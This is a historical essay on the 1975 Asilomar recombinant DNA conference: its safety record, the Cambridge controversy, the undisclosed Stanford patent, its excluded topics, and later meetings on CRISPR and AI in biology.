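| Berg | 1977: the controversy had become "nightmarish". 1995, with Singer: the fears were unfounded but caution paid off. 2008: the guidelines were "remarkably effective" | Scientists raised the alarm; they graded the risks; the press attended; most researchers worked in public institutions | 1995, with Singer: regulators could use revisable rules for other hazards. 2008: a meeting on disputes over values would probably fail |
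| Singer | 1979: right to pause, but with many regrettable consequences. 1995: as Berg | 1979: the technique could spread very quickly. 1995: openness and revisable rules. Silent on foreign attendance | 1979: "very hard to answer". 1995: as Berg on rules; silent on holding another such meeting |
| Baltimore | 2017: a landmark in social responsibility, but the guidelines were too strict | 2017: rules without legal force; scientists as judges; foreign attendance. Silent on commercial interests | 2017: questions about embryos and gene alteration need a process with more of the public |

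## Does the record support the organizers' account, and could the meeting be repeated?

The record supports part of the organizers' account. Research resumed in 1975 and flourished, and nobody has reported an epidemic caused by an escaped recombinant organism. But the safety record cannot show that the rules prevented harm, and public consent came slowly, largely through decisions that other people made after the conference. Organizers of later meetings have also found the agreement of 1975 hard to repeat.

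### Did the rules prevent harm?

People who call the conference a success may mean that it prevented harm or that it kept research going with the public's consent. The clean safety record cannot show whether the conference prevented harm, because the record would be just as clean if the organisms had been harmless anyway.

A better test is what happened after NIH began to relax the rules at the end of 1978. If containment had been preventing illness, some illness should have appeared as researchers did more experiments with less containment. None has been reported. This suggests that most experiments had never needed strict containment. It is weaker evidence about the riskiest work, such as cloning toxin genes, which regulators had more reason to keep restricting.

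Scientists also learned why the usual experiments were safe. Many genes of animals and other complex organisms contain introns, stretches that bacteria cannot remove, so bacteria generally cannot make the proteins those genes encode. Yi counts this discovery among the reasons NIH relaxed its rules. At a 1977 conference in Falmouth, specialists dismissed the idea that K-12 could easily become a dangerous gut bacterium. Fredrickson points out that the plasmid group had made similar calculations for Asilomar, but the debate there moved too fast for people to absorb them.

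Some of the reassurance was already in writing by February 1975, and a few people at the meeting had better grounds for their guesses than Baltimore later acknowledged.

### Did the public consent?

Berg made the second claim most plainly at the twenty-fifth anniversary in 2000. He said the conference's main achievement was public trust, which led to "public acceptance of the belief that science was in reasonably responsible hands" (quoted in Krieger, 2000, *Genetic researchers cite specter of profits*).

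The organizers' account is hard to reconcile with the years just after the conference. In Issues in Science and Technology, Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha quote Senator Kennedy's complaint that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private."

In the spring of 1976, people in Cambridge, Massachusetts, learned that Harvard planned to turn two rooms into a P3 laboratory, which would have the second-highest level of physical containment. *Eine Kontroverse auf Tape* (Leber, 2025) recounts that some of Harvard's own biologists objected, among them Ruth Hubbard and the Nobel laureate George Wald. After talking to them, Mayor Alfred Vellucci proposed a public hearing. The city council held two, appointed the citizens' committee that Baltimore later praised, and in 1977 passed the country's first local ordinance on recombinant DNA research. In March of that year, protesters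 disrupted a National Academy of Sciences forum in Washington, chanting "we will not be cloned".

Victor McElheny covered the conference for *The New York Times*. He later wrote in Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* that the potential benefits had "walked a knife edge" between outright bans and rules that let an industry grow.

The research survived, but in Cambridge it survived because citizens reviewed it and councillors passed a binding law, neither of which the organizers had planned. A 2019 documentary credits the ordinance with creating the conditions for the biotechnology companies that later filled the city's Kendall Square. Leber thinks the Cambridge episode was less revolutionary than people have made it out to be. Even so, it counts against the fear that any law would have stifled the field.

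Jasanoff and her co-authors also reject the absence of a federal law as a measure of success. They argue that trust took decades to build, and that scientists repeatedly had to add new oversight, such as the committees that review stem-cell research. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, goes further and argues that self-regulation brought acquiescence at first but eventually "reactive distrust".

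Hurlbut's long-run claim is hard to establish. People who distrust modified crops may be reacting to large agricultural companies, as Singer suspected, rather than to a meeting in 1975. The short-run evidence is stronger. Singer faced a hostile hearing in Cambridge only 16 months after the conference, so the participants had evidently not settled the matter for everyone else.

### Public funding and private patents

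Berg wrote in 2008 that scientists could speak freely in 1975 because most of them worked in public institutions. Yi's archival research shows that commercial interests were already present and that Berg knew it.

Cohen reported the invention to Stanford's licensing office on 24 June 1974, a month before *Science* printed the Berg letter, which he had signed. On 23 January 1975, two months after Stanford applied for the patent, John Morrow wrote to Berg about the application. Stanford had not named Morrow as an inventor, although he was first author of the frog DNA paper. He also asked Cohen and Boyer how they could patent work that NIH had mostly paid for. By 10 February, people meeting in Berg's office had discussed whether Stanford should give the invention to an outside body, drop the application or continue with it.

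Berg worried that publicity about the patent would derail the discussion of safety, and most participants did not hear of it. Cohen's co-author Robert Helling had heard of it and asked Cohen about it at the conference. Helling recalled that Cohen refused to discuss it.

The historian Matthew Cobb (2025) argues in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* that the secrecy mattered because, if the news had come out, self-regulation would have looked like "a way of getting rich quick". That impression would have been unfair to most of the participants, and perhaps to Cohen, who said that he would not profit personally. But Boyer co-founded Genentech in April 1976, 14 months after the conference.

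Berg was therefore right about where the scientists worked, but he left out something he knew at the time. The meeting may have gone smoothly partly because few people there knew how much money was at stake. Anyone planning another such meeting could not count on that ignorance and should not want to.

### What the narrow agenda left out

Berg had seen a broader discussion in the summer of 1971, when he described his SV40 plans at a summer school in Erice, Sicily, and about 80 people stayed until midnight to drink beer and argue about them. According to the journalist John Lear, whose account is cited in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025), the young Europeans wanted to talk about human engineering and the memory of Hitler, while Berg wanted to talk about health hazards but got no chance to.

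The organizers left ethics off the agenda and also kept away some people who would have raised it. Donald Brown, who led the working group on complex organisms, asked Ethan Signer of MIT about the risks. Signer replied by proposing a discussion of eugenics and of who should control research, and the organizers did not invite him.

Science for the People was absent partly by choice. Jonathan King, a member, thought sending "one left guy" to a conference of 150 people would have been "a set-up". Brenner regretted the group's absence and said that most participants read its open letter and threw it away.

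According to Jasanoff and her co-authors, the participants also left out the deliberate release of modified organisms, the effects on farmers and the ownership of the technology. Nobody came from the developing world. The omitted subjects later dominated the disputes over modified crops. Jasanoff and her co-authors see those disputes as the public reopening everything the organizers had excluded.

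The critics and the organizers can both be right. A narrow agenda made it easier for 150 biologists to agree by noon on the last day, but it gave other people no reason to consider the matter settled. The organizers' best defense is that somebody had to decide whether experiments could resume, and debating eugenics would not have helped them choose which safety cabinet to use.

### Weapons and compliance

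Baltimore told the opening session that recombinant DNA was "possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare" and that the meeting was not designed to deal with it. The plasmid group wanted the final statement to call for a treaty against altering microbes for military use. When participants asked on the last morning why the organizers had left this out, Baltimore said that opinion at the meeting was split. Some people had told him it was a question of free inquiry. Berg proposed a compromise saying that some experiments should not be done with any containment then available, and nearly everyone accepted it.

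Matthew Meselson of Harvard could have said more about weapons than almost anyone who attended. He had isolated the first restriction enzyme and helped persuade President Nixon to give up the American biological weapons program in 1969. Cobb found no sign in Berg's or Meselson's papers that Berg had considered inviting him.

Baltimore's claim that everyone obeyed the moratorium had one serious exception, the Soviet Union. Before the conference, the Soviet government had started a secret program called FERMENT to make biological weapons with recombinant DNA. Cobb writes that members of the Soviet delegation at Asilomar were involved in the weapons work. According to Fredrickson, a spokesman for the delegation said at the end of the conference that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community.

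Meselson could probably not have changed this. The Soviet Union had signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons and pursued them anyway, so a conference statement was unlikely to stop it. But the episode weakens Baltimore's argument that foreign attendance was "key", since the Soviet scientists attended. It also limits what Berg's safety record covers, because the organizers wrote their rules to prevent accidents, not to stop a government that meant to cause harm.

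Not everyone in California followed the later NIH guidelines, either. In January 1977 Axel Ullrich, a young researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, began cloning the rat insulin gene in a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. Yi describes this as a mistake, but the researchers kept working with the bacteria after they discovered the breach on 4 February, and destroyed them only later. They were racing other laboratories to clone insulin, and someone who observed Boyer's laboratory at the time reported that "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". Scientists had found it easier to wait seven months for a conference than to follow detailed rules for years while competing for a valuable drug.

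### How far to trust the participants' memories

Most of the organizers' testimony is recollection, and Leber reviews why historians treat such evidence carefully. People remember selectively and in light of the present, and scientists often repeat well-practiced stories about their own field. One remedy is to check these accounts against documents from the time. Berg's 2008 essay can be checked this way against the letters about Stanford's patent.

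Recollections of the same event can soon differ. Berg invited the Danish immunologist Niels Jerne to join the organizing committee, but Jerne took no part and missed the conference. About two weeks later he told Berg that he had been in bed with a fever. A year later John Tooze, of the European Molecular Biology Organization, recalled a telephone call in which Jerne said that he might have to be in Japan, and that "the whole damn thing was wrong". Both explanations could be true, but they would give a historian different impressions of how much support the conference had.

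Historians can distort the record too. Leber argues that an MIT collection of interviews, begun in 1975 partly to challenge the myth that science is neutral, helped create a new myth about Cambridge by making it the center of the story.

In *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* (Cernea Clark, 2025), the historian Luis Campos identifies three competing versions of the conference: a model of responsible self-government, a needless disruption of science, and a self-serving attempt by an elite to escape regulation. Berg's 2008 essay belongs to the first, Watson's complaints to the second, and much of the academic criticism to the third.

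### The anniversary meeting of 2000

Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers at the 1975 conference, brought many of its leaders back to Asilomar in February 2000 to discuss whether they could achieve the same result again. About 50 people came, including historians, ethicists and officials. The Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015) reprints part of Capron's account. He reports a consensus that the 1975 conference succeeded only because its organizers confined it to questions of safety.

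That goes further than Berg and Singer's 1995 defense of the narrow agenda. It is also the opinion of a group that included many of the original participants, reported 15 years later, so it does not independently confirm the organizers' account.

In 2000 the agenda was broad and commercial interests were obvious. Five months earlier Jesse Gelsinger, aged 18, had died in a gene therapy experiment at the University of Pennsylvania. The director of the institute that developed the therapy had founded a company that helped finance it. Medical centers then told NIH of 691 serious adverse effects in gene therapy experiments, and a congressman's review found that 652 of them had been reported late.

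The participants debated whether researchers should have to report failures to NIH, which could publish them, as well as to the Food and Drug Administration, which kept them confidential. They planned no formal statement. Singer said, "We did not foresee the emergence of venture capital", and complained of researchers who oversold their work and kept adverse effects quiet. Berg described this kind of obstacle to openness eight years later.

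### Germline editing in 2015 and after

In January 2015 a small group met in Napa, California, to discuss CRISPR, a cheap and precise new method of editing genes. Henry Greely, a Stanford law professor who took part, described what followed in Stanford Law School's *Of Science, CRISPR-Cas9, and Asilomar* (2015). In March, 18 people, including Berg and Baltimore, published an article in *Science* that strongly discouraged "any attempts at germline genome modification for clinical application in humans" while society discussed the issue. Greely took this to cover making babies but not laboratory research on cells. Greely and one other signatory were the only non-scientists who signed the article.

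Scientists had again raised the alarm themselves, before anyone was known to have made an edited baby. But people now disagreed about whether anyone should edit the germline at all, and two research institutions were fighting over patents that might earn more than a billion dollars in royalties. The signatories also set no end date for the pause, whereas in 1974 scientists only had to wait for a conference a few months away.

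Greely thought few people would want to edit embryos, since most couples at risk of passing on a disease could have their embryos tested instead. He wrote that anyone who tried without a decade or more of preliminary research would have to be "criminally reckless, or insane". In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He Jiankui defended the work days later at an international summit in Hong Kong. Baltimore, who chaired the summit, called the work a failure of self-regulation by scientists. A Chinese court sent He Jiankui to prison in 2019.

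Greely was probably right that demand was small, but it took only one willing scientist, He Jiankui, to go against the 2015 appeal. The appeal may still have discouraged others, and it helped establish that He had broken a widely shared norm. However, a court punished him, which the signatories had no power to do.

Greely also concluded that there were too few examples to judge whether Asilomar's method works. In Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars*, he found only one other clear case, a 2010 meeting at Asilomar on deliberately altering the climate. Nearly 200 experts there made five broad recommendations, such as involving the public, but apparently did not call for a moratorium.

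### The Spirit of Asilomar, 2025

For the fiftieth anniversary, Campos and his colleagues set out to correct the exclusions of the first conference. They invited about 300 people from six continents, twice as many as in 1975. A fifth of the participants were early in their careers, and social scientists, Indigenous representatives, activists and artists also came. Biological weapons were now on the agenda, along with AI, synthetic cells, the release of modified organisms and public involvement.

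The participants had no single question to answer, so they did not try to reach a single agreement. They drafted statements called "entreaties" and revised them over three months. According to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*, they published 27, each supported by at least 10 percent of attendees. About 30 people could therefore publish an entreaty without the support of the other 270, whereas in 1975 no more than about five participants had voted against the statement.

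Even this meeting did not satisfy those who wanted outsiders to have a say. *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025), published by GMWatch, which campaigns against genetically modified crops, reports that 49 organizations rejected the meeting as "a closed-door event of screened participants". Some critics of biotechnology had applied but were not admitted. Cobb noticed that, despite the long agenda, nobody debated the editing of human embryos or experiments that make viruses more dangerous.

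The day after the summit, the Hoover Institution held a workshop on the same themes for 50 scholars, officials and industry leaders. The entreaties may still influence regulators, particularly the detailed ones on weapons and on releasing organisms. But nobody adopted them as interim rules the way the NIH committee adopted the provisional statement the day after the 1975 conference.

The organizers met before the technique had spread, and the small size of the field may have mattered as much as the agenda. In Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025), the microbiologist Michael Imperiale says that only "a very tiny number of people" did this work in 1975, so experts could keep it more or less under control. The tools are now cheap and widespread, and he finds it hard to imagine such a meeting happening again.

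### Public funding and AI

At the 2025 summit, some participants tried to adapt the 1975 rules to AI models used in biology. They proposed "data access levels" modeled on laboratory biosafety levels, with tighter control of riskier models, but warned that these would not be enough on their own. They also discussed Evo 2, a model that generates genetic sequences, whose developers had left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. Within a month of publication, a user had put the data back and posted the altered model online. Unlike Brenner's weakened bacteria, a published model remains usable outside the laboratory, and other people can undo its safeguards.

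Berg's condition about public institutions is also unmet, since companies lead AI research. Cobb argues that it is too late to do much to restrict a technology once large financial interests are involved, but the history of Genentech suggests that this is too pessimistic. In 1977 the company chose to build an artificial insulin gene, partly to avoid the strict containment that NIH required for natural human DNA, so the rules did affect a business's decisions. But Boyer was still running a university laboratory under NIH guidelines, and NIH could withhold grants from laboratories that disobeyed. An AI company that pays for its own research has no grant to lose, so voluntary rules like those of 1975 would need some other means of enforcement.
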